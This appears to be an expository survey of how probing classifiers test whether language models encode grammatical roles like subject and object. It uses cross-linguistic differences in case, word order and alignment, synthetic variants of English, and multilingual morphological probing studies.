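# Using differences between languages to separate surface cues from abstract structure in language models

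## How differences between languages can test what a model represents

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. To find out what the model has learned, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that uses those numbers to predict a property such as whether a word is a noun or which noun is the subject of a verb. Developers can also train probes to flag harmful requests or deceptive answers in a deployed model. They train most of these monitors on English text and then run them on whatever language people write in.

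A probe can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Suppose a probe labels *dog* as the subject of "The dog chewed the bone." It may have detected the model's representation of a relation between *dog* and *chewed*. But it could also have relied on *dog* being the first noun, or on the fact that dogs chew things and bones do not. Either cue would give the right label for most English sentences, so high accuracy does not show which explanation is correct. Position and word meaning are surface cues here, which are visible features of the text that usually accompany a property without being that property. A structural encoding represents the relation itself and stays the same when the surface cues for it change.

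People can usually tell which noun is the subject of a clause from word meaning alone. Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*. They took clauses with a subject and an object from ordinary English and Russian text, removed the word order and the endings, and asked people which of the two nouns was doing the action. People chose correctly about 89 percent of the time in English and 87 percent in Russian. A neural classifier reached a median of 87 percent on a similar task in 30 languages, though its input kept any case endings the nouns had in the text. A subject probe with an accuracy in the high eighties may therefore be detecting no grammar. Grammar matters in the remaining 10 to 15 percent of clauses, such as "Ray helped Lu," where either person could be the helper.

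Other languages help because they express the same relation differently. In *LINSPECTOR*, a set of probing tests for 24 languages, Şahin, Vania and colleagues (2020) describe English as an outlier because it uses word order and small function words to express what many languages express inside the word. Their example is the Turkish *katılamayanlardan*, a single word meaning roughly "he or she is one of the people who cannot participate."

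### Probes and control tasks

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers for every token (a word or a piece of one), updates it using the surrounding tokens, and passes the result to the next layer. These lists are the model's activations. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the model as a function *f*, its activations at layer *l* for an input *x* as *f*<sub>*l*</sub>(*x*), and the probe as a second function *g* that maps those activations to a property *z*. The researcher trains only *g*, on examples labeled with the correct value of *z*.

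The resulting score depends on *g* as well as on *f*. If the activations still identify each word, a large enough probe with enough examples can simply memorize which words tend to carry which labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a way to measure this. For every word in the vocabulary they drew a random part-of-speech label and gave it to all occurrences of that word, whatever the context. This is a control task, and since the labels follow no linguistic rule, a probe can learn them only by recognizing words and memorizing. They then defined

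selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with one hidden layer, trained on activations from the 2018 language model ELMo, scored 97.3 percent on real parts of speech and 92.8 percent on random labels, a selectivity of 4.5. A linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, a selectivity of 26.0. Their accuracies on real parts of speech were too similar to give a reason for preferring either probe.

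The larger probe repeatedly mislabeled *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. The linear probe made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe was combining two signals, the final *-s* and the word's status as a name, into a category that the model may not have represented. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), which fits the idea that probes on the first layer relied on word identity.

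In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the random labels in control tasks do not resemble language. *Love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same label every time, so the ideal solution is pure memorization. Belinkov adds that the method suits properties of single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. Researchers still use the method and have adapted it to cues other than word identity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents selectivity as the baseline for a probe's accuracy. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when patched in elsewhere. Early steps work more often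 than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test for this, one of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.

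That control worked because the experimenters already suspected position and had many cases in which position did not match success. A low score on random labels would not have been enough to rule out a surface cue. For example, a linear probe on Turkish could have excellent selectivity and still find objects by their accusative ending. The probe would not be memorizing, and the ending really is in the activations, but it is still a surface cue. Detecting this requires sentences in which a noun has the ending without being an object, or is an object without the ending.

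### Word order, case, agreement and alignment

Linguists label the participants in a clause with three letters. A is the subject of a transitive verb (one with an object), O is that object, and S is the subject of an intransitive verb, such as "the dog" in "The dog slept." Some linguists use P instead of O.

English uses word order to show who did what to whom. In "The dog chased the cat", the order is subject, verb, object, and swapping the nouns reverses the event. Dryer's *Order of Subject, Object and Verb* classifies 1,376 languages by their dominant order. Subject–object–verb (SOV) is the most common, with 564 languages, followed by SVO with 488, while 189 have no dominant order. Only 40 have a dominant order that puts the object before the subject. "The earlier noun is the subject" is therefore a good rule in nearly all languages. To find sentences where it fails, a researcher needs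 languages with flexible order, where speakers can and do put the object first, rather than just a larger sample of languages.

**Case marking** shows a noun's role with an ending or a particle. *Resources for Turkish Dependency Parsing* (Türk, Atmaca and colleagues, 2020) gives the Turkish sentence *Fatma Ahmet-i gör-dü*, word for word "Fatma Ahmet-ACCUSATIVE see-PAST," meaning "Fatma saw Ahmet." The *-i* marks Ahmet as the object, and the three words can appear in any order. Case does not always distinguish subject from object. The Russian noun *stol* "table," for example, has the same form in the nominative and the accusative. This overlap, called syncretism, occurs in inanimate masculine nouns generally (Levshina, 2021, *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object*).

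**Agreement** puts information about a noun on another word, usually the verb. In the German *Der Lehrer trink-t das Wasser*, "the teacher drink-3SG the water," the *-t* matches a third-person singular subject. Both nouns are third-person singular, so the ending doesn't show which one is the subject. In *Die Lehrer trink-en das Wasser*, "the teachers drink-3PL the water," the verb is plural and only *die Lehrer* matches it.

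**Alignment** concerns which roles a language treats alike. English pronouns group S with A: "she laughed," "she saw Diego," but "Diego saw her." That is nominative alignment. Ergative alignment groups S with O, and Basque is the standard example:

- *Martin etorri da*, "Martin arrived has": "Martin has arrived."
- *Martin-ek Diego ikusi du*, "Martin-ERGATIVE Diego seen has": "Martin has seen Diego."

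In Basque, "Martin" takes the ending *-ek* as the subject of "see" but no ending as the subject of "arrive," just as "Diego" has no ending as an object. In *Alignment of Case Marking of Full Noun Phrases*, Comrie samples 190 languages and counts 98 that do not distinguish these three roles by case on full nouns, 52 with nominative alignment and 32 with ergative alignment. He puts Basque in a separate, small "active" class because a substantial set of its intransitive verbs take subjects in the ergative form, and dialects differ in how many do. Researchers who test language models mostly call Basque ergative, which is a fair simplification if one remembers that some of its intransitive subjects are marked like transitive subjects.

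A single transitive sentence can't show a language's alignment because it contains no intransitive subject (S). So in *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues (2021) trained probes only on transitive subjects (A) and objects (O), then tested how the probes classified S.

### Four probes and three sentences

Four hypothetical probes for identifying A use different rules. The position probe picks the earlier noun. The ending probe picks the noun without an accusative ending if the other noun has one. The animacy probe picks the noun that refers to a living thing. The role probe responds to the relation between noun and verb. When a rule gives no answer, the probe chooses at random.

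| Sentence | Position | Ending | Animacy | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The dog chewed the bone." | dog (right) | guess | dog (right) | dog (right) |
| *Ahmet-i Fatma gör-dü*, "Fatma saw Ahmet" | Ahmet (wrong) | Fatma (right) | guess | Fatma (right) |
| "The map baffled the traveler." | map (right) | guess | traveler (wrong) | map (right) |

In the English sentence about the dog and the bone, position, animacy and role coincide, as they do in most English sentences. Only the Turkish sentence separates position from role. The English sentence about the map and the traveler separates animacy from role, so data from other languages are needed only for cues that English keeps fixed. The probe that relies on endings gives no wrong answers in these examples, but it guesses on English sentences, which can be detected only over many sentences.

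The table leaves out a harder case, in which a probe uses the accusative ending where there is one and position where there is not. Such a probe would pass all three tests even if the model did not represent role. Training the probe only on English nouns rules this out, because they have no accusative ending and so the probe cannot learn the Turkish half of the rule. If it still picks Fatma as the subject, and picks Ahmet when the names trade places (*Fatma-yı Ahmet gör-dü*), then the model must represent Turkish and English subjects in a partly similar way. Papadimitriou and colleagues left out pronouns, which would spoil the design because *she* and *her* do differ by role.

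Average accuracy on ordinary text would hide all this. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025), which presents a benchmark of written Turkish, reports that the orders OSV, OVS, VSO and VOS together make up 3.07 percent of clauses with an overt subject and object. The position probe would therefore score about 97 percent on these clauses, even though Turkish is known for free word order. It would do worse on speech, since the object came before the subject in a little over a fifth of a sample of 500 spontaneous utterances that Türk and colleagues cite. Suitable sentences are even rarer because 73.64 percent of finite clauses in TrGLUE omit the subject. Researchers therefore have to collect object-first sentences deliberately and report results on them separately.

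The animacy probe is also realistic. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews behavioral studies in which people more readily take animate nouns as agents and process them more easily in first position. When Papadimitriou and colleagues held the role constant, their probes still gave animate nouns about a 16 percent higher probability of the A label. Actual probes probably rely on a mixture of information, so the practical question is how much accuracy remains when each cue points to the wrong label.

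### Languages as a natural experiment

In a natural experiment, researchers compare cases in which the factor of interest already varies. For example, English and Turkish speakers can describe the same event, one person seeing another, but the two languages mark who saw whom differently. If a probe's answers track these roles in both languages, they cannot depend on the cue that changed.

A weakness of comparing languages is that their cues are not randomly assigned. Levshina finds in corpora of 30 languages that those with rigid word order tend to lack case marking, and Dryer notes that many other features of a language can be predicted statistically from its order of verb and object. Russian has looser word order than English and more case endings, but it may also differ in how well the nouns alone indicate which one is the subject. Case-marking languages tend to be stricter about which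 nouns can be subjects, and a sentence like "The map baffled the traveler" can sound unnatural in them. An animacy probe might therefore do better in the same languages that a researcher chose to make a position probe fail. The size of this effect is unclear, since the Russian speakers in the experiment by Mahowald and colleagues did no better than the English speakers when grammatical cues were removed.

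A difference in the amount of training text can look like a difference in grammar. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests models on polarity items, words like *any* that normally need a negation or something similar nearby. On the easier Turkish items, a small Turkish-only model trained on 100 megabytes of text scored 81.4 percent, while its counterpart trained on a gigabyte scored 99.1 percent. Across all the Turkish items, the model trained on less text scored 62.7 percent, its worst result in any language, which the paper attributes to word segmentation. The Turkish negative suffix sits in the middle of the verb, where the software that cuts words into tokens is least reliable. A different model, whose tokens keep the suffix joined to the one after it, scored 75.5 percent with less training data.

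Segmentation can also ruin the measurement. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) scrambled sentences and checked whether models could still restore a hidden word exactly. Turkish words break into so many pieces that the models scored near zero with or without scrambling. The lack of a difference is not evidence that word order doesn't matter to the models in Turkish, because the test could not have detected an effect.

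Script is another confound. Turkish and English share an alphabet and therefore some tokens, especially names, while Russian and English do not. A probe that transfers from English to Turkish but not to Russian may therefore fail because the script differs. Related languages also inherit grammar from a common ancestor, and statistics across languages have to allow for this. The 24 languages studied by Papadimitriou and colleagues included Basque and two partly ergative languages, Hindi and Urdu, which are so similar that they should hardly count as two independent observations.

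### Decodable, shared, used

If a probe finds subjects in Turkish and beats its controls, subjecthood is **decodable**, meaning that the activations contain enough information to recover it. In a language with case marking, such as Turkish, this is weak evidence of abstract structure, because the form of a noun often reveals its role before the model processes it.

Zero-shot transfer tests whether languages share a code by applying a probe trained in one language to another without retraining. If transfer fails, the model may still represent subjecthood in both languages, but in unrelated formats that each need their own probe. Success rules out cues that exist only in the training language, such as a particular ending. It does not rule out animacy, because the word for "dog" refers to a living thing in every language, so it is useful to compare any transfer score with the 87 percent that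 words alone can support.

Successful transfer also doesn't establish that the model uses the property when it produces text. Researchers train the probe after the model, and nothing in that procedure connects the probe's answer to the model's output. Belinkov describes experiments with Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value for a property, so the model had no reason to track it, yet probes still recovered it. Other results in Belinkov's review are mixed. Lovering and colleagues found that the more easily a property could be extracted, the more the model's predictions agreed with it, while Tamkin and colleagues found that the features with high probing scores were often not those that mattered when they trained the model further on the same task.

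Showing that a model uses a representation requires a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation and measures the effect on the output. If changing whatever encodes the subject's grammatical number in "The dogs near the tree" shifts the model's next word from *are* to *is*, the model was relying on that encoding. Monitoring does not require this evidence, because a monitor can flag harmful text using a property that the model itself does not use, as long as that property can be decoded, in the same format, in the languages that users write.

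## English rewritten with other word orders and case systems

Turkish and English differ in their endings, word order, vocabulary and the texts people write in them, so a researcher who compares the two can't easily tell which difference matters. Gulordava and colleagues found that neural networks predicted verb agreement worse in English than in Russian, Italian and Hebrew, while Ravfogel, Tyers and Goldberg found that they did worse in Basque than in English. Each language had its own corpus, so grammar was only one possible reason for these results. To avoid this problem, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Linzen (2019), in *Studying the Inductive Biases of RNNs with Synthetic Variations of Natural Languages*, changed the word order of English or gave its nouns case endings, left the rest alone, and trained the same kind of network on each version.

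### One sentence in seven versions

A program created the new versions of English from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of newspaper text in which experts have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence. It moved each verb's subject and object, together with all the words that depend on them, or attached invented endings to the nouns. Here is one sentence in some of the resulting languages, with hyphens added.

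| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | they say the broker took them out for lunch frequently |
| SOV | they the broker them took out frequently for lunch say |
| VOS | say took out frequently them the broker for lunch they |
| OVS | them took out frequently the broker for lunch say they |
| Unambiguous case | they-kon say the broker-kar took they-ker out for lunch frequently |
| Partly syncretic case | they-kon say the broker-kar took they-kar out for lunch frequently |
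| Number only | they-ker say the broker-kin took they-ker out for lunch frequently |

In the unambiguous system, *-kar* marks a singular subject, *-kon* a plural subject, *-kin* a singular object and *-ker* a plural object. The partly syncretic system, which imitates Basque, uses *-kar* for plural objects as well as singular subjects. In the last system *-kin* means singular and *-ker* means plural, whatever the noun's role. Verbs, whose endings the table leaves out, repeat the endings of their subject and object, so *took* becomes *took-kar-ker* in the unambiguous system.

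The program then deleted one verb, and the network had to predict whether that verb's subject was singular or plural and whether its object was singular, plural or absent. For *took*, the answer is a singular subject and a plural object in every version. The network was an LSTM, a recurrent design that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. It received each word both as a whole and as short strings of letters, so it had access to the endings. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on about 35,000 sentences and averaged their results over four training runs.

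Unlike in probing, the network learned the task directly from labeled examples, and nobody inspected its activations. Its accuracy shows how much a network of this kind can learn from a given grammar, but any claim about structural encoding has to be inferred from the pattern of errors. On English in its usual word order, networks that predicted both subject and object reached 95.7 and 90.0 percent, compared with 94.7 and 88.9 percent for networks that predicted only one. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the two tasks share an abstract skill, such as finding the main noun of a phrase. However, the gain is only about one point and could also come from the network learning that a verb's subject cannot also be its object.

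### Recency and attractors

An attractor is a noun that comes between a verb and its subject or object and has the opposite number from that subject or object. In "The gap between winners and losers will grow," the plural nouns may draw a model toward a plural verb. The table below counts only attractors that are arguments (subjects or objects) of a verb.

| Order | Subject accuracy (%) | Sentences with an attractor for the subject (%) | Object accuracy (%) |
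|---|---|---|---|
| SVO | 95.4 | 13.2 | 87.3 |
| SOV | 90.6 | 78.1 | 79.2 |
| VOS | 89.5 | 69.5 | 84.0 |
| VSO | 95.1 | 6.7 | 82.8 |
| OSV | 93.6 | 14.8 | 78.9 |
| OVS | 95.7 | 8.1 | 83.7 |
| Flexible | 88.6 | 32.2 | 74.1 |

The SOV and VOS languages had by far the most attractors and the lowest subject accuracy of any fixed order. In the SOV version of the example, the clause about the broker comes between *they* and *say*. Across the versions, attractor frequency accounted for 61 percent of the variation in subject accuracy. How common an order is among the world's languages made no visible difference. Subject accuracy was highest for OVS, which about 1 percent of languages use.

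In the flexible version, the program picked one of the six word orders at random for each sentence. The network completely missed about 40 percent of the objects. This is weak evidence about the network's abilities, because "the lawyer saw the doctor" is ambiguous if either noun can be the subject. Meaning sometimes shows which noun is the subject, as in "the apples ate the man," but a network can't learn much about what eats what from 35,000 sentences.

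Attractors might make sentences harder even if the network has no preference for nearby nouns. To test for this preference, Ravfogel and colleagues removed every sentence with a direct object from the SOV and VOS training data. In SOV sentences without objects, the subject is both the first argument of its clause and the argument closest to the verb. These two ways of identifying the subject give different answers only in sentences with an object, which the network first saw in the test.

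| Test sentences | Subject accuracy, SOV (%) | Subject accuracy, VOS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Object with the opposite number from the subject | 60.3 | 48.3 |
| Object with the same number as the subject | 92.8 | 94.0 |
| No object, but another noun with the opposite number intervenes | 79.2 | 83.1 |

Together with the attractor counts, this result suggests that the network tends to favor nearby nouns, but not that it follows a fixed rule. Ravfogel and colleagues make a stronger claim, calling the result strong evidence for a recency bias, in which the network takes the argument next to the verb as the subject. A network that always did this would score close to zero on the first row, because the object next to the verb has the wrong number by design. Scores of 60 and 48 percent are roughly what a network would get by choosing between the two nouns at random. The network clearly hadn't learned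 that the subject is the argument farther from the verb.

An LSTM has to carry the subject forward through every intervening word. A transformer, the design behind current language models, can draw on any earlier word directly, so it need not have the same bias. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small English transformers through training on sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know." The models first preferred whichever verb form was more frequent, for example *is* over *are*. They then began to match the verb to the noun just before it, and accuracy fell sharply on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. Accuracy improved on all sentence types only later. The average over all types hid most of this, because gains on some sentences offset losses on others.

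Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, ran a modern version of the withheld-sentences test on a different construction. They removed every noun phrase with more than one modifier from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, so their transformers could read "two dogs" and "fluffy dogs" but never "two fluffy dogs." The models still preferred the normal order to the reversed one in 70 to 76 percent of test pairs, depending on model size. How strongly each type of modifier is associated with its noun did not explain the preference. The text did retain some indirect evidence about order, because numerals and adjectives sometimes followed their noun, as in "step 5," while words like *these* never did. The experiment shows that a transformer can extend a grammar sensibly beyond its training data, but not that it would find the subject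 in an unfamiliar SOV sentence.

### Reading the endings

Case endings nearly eliminated the errors. Each cell gives subject accuracy, then object accuracy, in percent.

| Endings on nouns | Flexible order | VOS | OVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 / 74.1 | 89.5 / 84.0 | 95.7 / 83.7 |
| Unambiguous | 99.2 / 98.7 | 98.9 / 99.5 | 99.5 / 98.6 |
| Partly syncretic | 99.3 / 93.6 | 99.1 / 97.1 | 99.4 / 97.8 |
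| Number only | 96.0 / 86.1 | 96.9 / 93.6 | 99.6 / 96.8 |

Even if case marking improves a network's accuracy, it may not help the network work out who did what to whom. The suffix *-kar* means "singular subject," which is exactly the answer the network has to give. In a sentence with one verb, the network can get the right answer every time from a surface cue, by finding *-kar* or *-kon* anywhere in the sentence and ignoring the rest.

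Sentences with several clauses make this harder. When *took* is missing from the example, the sentence contains two subject endings, *-kon* on *they* and *-kar* on *broker*, and the network has to choose the right one. Choosing the closest subject ending works for *took* but fails for *say* in the VOS version, where *broker-kar* is closer to the gap than *they-kon*. Since the network reached 98.9 percent on VOS subjects, it probably did more than choose the closest ending.

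Even so, the network may not have needed clause structure. The endings on the remaining verb, *took-kar-ker*, match the broker and the object, which leaves only *they-kon* for the missing verb. A network could solve the sentence by matching endings and seeing what is left over. Ravfogel and colleagues tried marking fewer verbs in a preliminary experiment and saw no clear difference, but they describe this for the language without case endings on nouns, where such matching would not work. Reporting accuracy separately for sentences in which both shortcuts fail would make the test stronger.

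Partial syncretism seems to demand more, because *-kar* no longer identifies a subject. In a clause with one subject and one object, however, the combination of endings still gives the answer:

- *-kar* and *-kin*: singular subject, singular object
- *-kar* and *-kar*: singular subject, plural object
- *-kon* and *-kin*: plural subject, singular object
- *-kon* and *-kar*: plural subject, plural object

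The network can predict the subject's number from whether *-kon* is present, without identifying which *-kar* is the subject. This would explain why subject accuracy barely changed. Object accuracy fell from 98.7 to 93.6 percent under flexible order, possibly because a *-kar* from another clause is then easier to mistake for an object.

The number-only endings are a more informative test because they don't mark role. Under flexible order they still raised subject accuracy from 88.6 to 96.0 percent, which is about 70 percent of the gain from unambiguous case, compared with about half for objects. Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from marking which words are arguments, and these figures support that for subjects. Role matters only when a verb has both a subject and an object and they differ in number, and only 35 percent of the verbs had an object. A model could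 therefore average 96 percent and still often confuse roles in the sentences that test them. Natural syncretism has less uniform effects. In *Quantifying the cross-linguistic effects of syncretism on agreement attraction*, Turk and Neu (2026) found that it strengthened attraction in English models but not in Turkish ones.

Newer models can also pass tests of case marking by using surface cues. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) trained models on 96 artificial languages in which *ga* follows every subject and *o* every object. Their transformers preferred sentences like "mango ga controls owl o" to "mango o controls owl o" 97.7 percent of the time. In a sentence this simple, a model can reject the wrong version just because that version has two object markers and no subject marker. When the error was an intransitive verb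 in place of a transitive one, accuracy dropped to 81.0 percent.

### Transformers trained on altered grammars

Later researchers used the method to test which grammars language models learn easily. Languages that put the verb before the object usually have prepositions ("in the house"), and those that put the object first usually have postpositions ("the house in"). In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) broke five such correlations, one at a time, in English and in Japanese. They trained two kinds of transformer from scratch on 100 million words of each version. By the end of training, the models predicted the altered text about as well as the original in nine of ten comparisons. But when they had to choose between the correct and the reversed order, models trained on the altered languages lagged behind those trained on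 the originals over the course of training in all ten.

The slower learning may partly reflect errors in the rewriting. Xu and colleagues had to rely on automatic parsing and checked samples by hand. When they reversed verb and object in English, only 74.4 percent of the program's swaps were exactly right, and this was the only version that stayed significantly less predictable. Ravfogel and colleagues avoided this problem by using hand-annotated sentences, but their corpus was tiny.

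Deng, Xu and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Differences in Typological Alignment in Language Models' Treatment of Differential Argument Marking*, gave English a marker that appears only under certain conditions. Hebrew has such a marker, *et*, which goes before "the student" as an object but not before "a student." In one of their 18 altered versions of English, a marker follows the object if it is a living thing, so "The doctor helped the boy" needs the marker and "I read the book" must not have it. The small GPT-2 models they trained almost always put the marker in the right position under every rule, but were less accurate at distinguishing sentences that needed it from those that did not. When the marker and its condition involved the same noun, accuracy on this second task averaged 85 percent for rules that mark unusual cases, such as living objects, and 68 percent for rules that mark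 the usual ones. For rules that compare subject and object, it averaged 59 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Linear probes could decode animacy and definiteness from the models' activations, but the models often failed to apply this information to the marker. A test of position alone would have suggested that they had mastered the grammar.

The most elaborate study, *From Parallels to Divergence* (Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2026), varies alignment as well as word order. The ending *-ca* marks the object in languages with nominative alignment ("I eats apple-ca") and the subject of a transitive verb in those with ergative alignment ("I-ca eats apple"). Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld converted English sentences into representations of their meaning, then generated sentences from these with 96 different grammars. They trained GPT-2 models on each resulting language and tested the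 models on 34 grammatical phenomena.

| Order | Nominative accuracy (%) | Ergative accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SVO | 94.1 | 89.3 |
| SOV | 87.0 | 84.6 |
| VOS | 86.2 | 89.0 |

Neither nominative nor ergative alignment is easier in itself. Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld propose that models benefit when transitive and intransitive sentences begin alike. In the nominative SVO language, "Mary sleeps" and "I eats apple-ca" both begin with a bare noun and a verb, whereas ergative marking on the transitive subject makes the first words differ. In VOS languages, the ergative system preserves the match. The proposal predicts the better alignment for all three orders, and the gap in scores between alignments is largest for SVO, where their overlap differs most. But this is only three comparisons, and overlap can't explain the differences between orders, since ergative SVO has none and still scores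 slightly higher than ergative VOS. If the explanation is right, the apparent preference for an abstract system of roles comes from repeated surface sequences.

As in the 2019 experiments, the models learned overt endings more easily than the absence of an ending. They also made errors that suggest they relied on local cues. In some embedded clauses, they preferred a wrong possessive ending because it made two neighboring words look like a possessor and its noun.

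### The cost of control

Rewriting one language removes differences in topic, vocabulary and amount of text, and generating languages from scratch gives even more control. *Left-Branching Transformers Excel at Right-Branching Languages* (Arzt, Hanbury and Blevins, 2026) built 192 languages from the same random grammar. They had the same sentence structures with the same probabilities and differed only in word order. Small transformers trained on 10 megabytes of each did worst on SVO languages. On natural languages, models with the same architecture did about equally well on SVO and SOV with 5 megabytes of text, and did best on SVO with a gigabyte.

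One likely reason for the reversal is that artificial sentences have no meaning. In real text, words restrict one another, so what comes before "ate" is probably a person or an animal, but the random grammar has no such restrictions. Verbs were the least predictable of the three main elements in the artificial languages and the most predictable in the natural ones. The advantage of SVO in natural text also may not come from word order, since SVO languages tend to have more and cleaner data.

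Rewriting English preserves its meaning, but it also preserves other cues to grammatical role. In the 2019 word-order experiments, pronouns kept their case forms, so *them* was recognizable as an object in any position. In the study of conditional markers, ordinary word order and agreement still identified the subject, so the marker was largely redundant for that purpose. Rewritten English can also be more regular than natural languages. The invented endings have no exceptions, and verbs repeat them letter for letter, while the German *-t* in *Der Lehrer trinkt* does not resemble *der*. Speakers of languages with flexible word order choose an order to emphasize something or to continue a topic, but the 2019 program chose one at random and used it in every clause of the sentence, so one intact clause could reveal the order of the next.

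A result found by altering one language may also not hold for others. Kallini and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-2 learned English more easily than versions of it with rules no human language has. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the comparison to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible languages. *Anything Goes?* (2025) likewise found no clean separation across languages. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) applied word shuffling to ten European languages. Irregular order generally made text harder to predict, but classifying the languages as fixed or free in word order did not explain the differences between them. Even with the careful design of Xu and colleagues, results differed between English and Japanese. Measured by predictability over the whole of training,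 real English was significantly easier than all five of its altered versions, but real Japanese was not significantly easier than any of its altered versions.

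## Morphological probes across 42 languages

Experiments with altered versions of English show what a network can learn from a given grammar, but not what a model trained on ordinary text in many languages represents. Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) studied the latter in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, using 247 small probing tasks in 42 languages from 10 families. Each task is to predict one grammatical tag of one word in a sentence. For example, in "I read your letter yesterday," the target word is *read* and the correct tense is "past."

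The study probed mBERT, from 2018, and XLM-RoBERTa, from 2019, which have only 178 million and 278 million parameters. Both are encoders, which process a whole sentence at once and learn by filling in hidden words. Most current language models are decoders, which process text from left to right and predict the next token. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, although researchers have since repeated some of them on larger models.

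### How far spelling goes

Each task combines a language, a part of speech (noun, proper noun, adjective or verb) and a feature (case, gender, number or tense). Acs and colleagues took the sentences from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated corpora. Each task has 2,000 sentences for training and 200 for testing, and no target word appears in both sets. The probe has one hidden layer of 50 units and receives the activations at the last piece of the target word, combined across layers. Most tasks have two or three possible tags, though Hungarian noun case has 18. Slavic languages account for almost a third of the tasks.

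Two baselines rely mostly on spelling. A character LSTM reads the sentence letter by letter and learns only from the 2,000 training examples. FastText was pretrained on a large amount of text, but it represents each word by the strings of letters inside it and ignores the rest of the sentence.

| Task | mBERT (%) | XLM-RoBERTa (%) | Character LSTM (%) | fastText (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun case | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
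| Noun number | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 |
| Verb number | 95.8 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Verb tense | 91.7 | 94.1 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Proper noun gender | 75.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 69.0 |
| All 247 tasks | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 | 83.3 |

Always choosing the most common tag would score 41.0 percent. For verb number, fastText reaches 95.2 percent without access to the subject, so XLM-RoBERTa's 97.0 percent is little evidence that it does more than read the verb's ending. Noun case is more interesting because the models beat fastText by 16 to 19 points.

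Probes on a version of mBERT with entirely random weights still scored 67.0 percent. Acs and colleagues conclude that random models mostly preserve word identity. But recognizing whole words can't have helped much, because the test words never occur as targets in training. Pieces of words do recur, and the last piece is often an ending. The likely explanation is that each ending had its own random vector and the probe learned which tag went with each vector.

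### Hiding and shuffling words

To find out where in the sentence the information lies, Acs and colleagues replaced parts of the input with mask tokens and trained new probes on the result. They masked the target word, the two words before it, the two words after it, or both pairs of neighboring words. In a separate test, they shuffled the words in the sentence.

| Change to the sentence | mBERT (%) | XLM-RoBERTa (%) | Character LSTM (%) |
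|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Target word hidden | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |
| Two words before hidden | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Two words after hidden | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Two words on each side hidden | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Words shuffled | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |

Hiding the target word lowers accuracy the most, but the probes on XLM-RoBERTa still identify the hidden word's tag 80 percent of the time, 20 points more than the character LSTM. This is the study's best evidence that the models encode more than the target's own ending. It isn't yet evidence of structure, because the endings of other words can also reveal the tag. For example, an article can reveal the gender of a hidden noun, and a plural verb can reveal the number of its hidden subject.

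The averages conceal large differences between language families. In the Uralic languages, such as Finnish and Hungarian, shuffling barely affects accuracy, while hiding the target lowers it by more than a fifth. Their nouns mark case with a suffix, so the probe needs little beyond the word itself. In Hindi and Urdu, by contrast, hiding the target usually has little effect, while hiding the two words after it lowers accuracy on case by more than a fifth.

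When Acs and colleagues grouped languages by the effects of these changes, the Uralic languages clustered with Basque and Turkish, which are unrelated to them but also build words from long strings of suffixes. German rarely grouped with anything. The effects varied more with the kind of tag than with the language. Case tasks in different languages, for example, resembled one another more than different tasks in the same language did.

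### Dividing the credit between positions

Hiding one word at a time can mislead when two words carry the same information, since the probe can use either. Acs and colleagues therefore calculated Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. They divided each sentence into nine positions: the target, the three words on each side, everything earlier and everything later. For any set *S* of visible positions, let

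*v*(*S*) = 100 × (accuracy with *S* visible − accuracy with nothing visible) / (accuracy with everything visible − accuracy with nothing visible).

Now uncover the positions one at a time, in random order, and record how much *v* rises at each step. The Shapley value of position *i* is its average rise over all possible orders:

φ(*i*) = (1/9) Σ [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / C(8, |*S*|).

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other eight positions, and C(8, |*S*|) is the number of sets of that size. The nine values add up to 100. Calculating them takes 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 probes per task and model.

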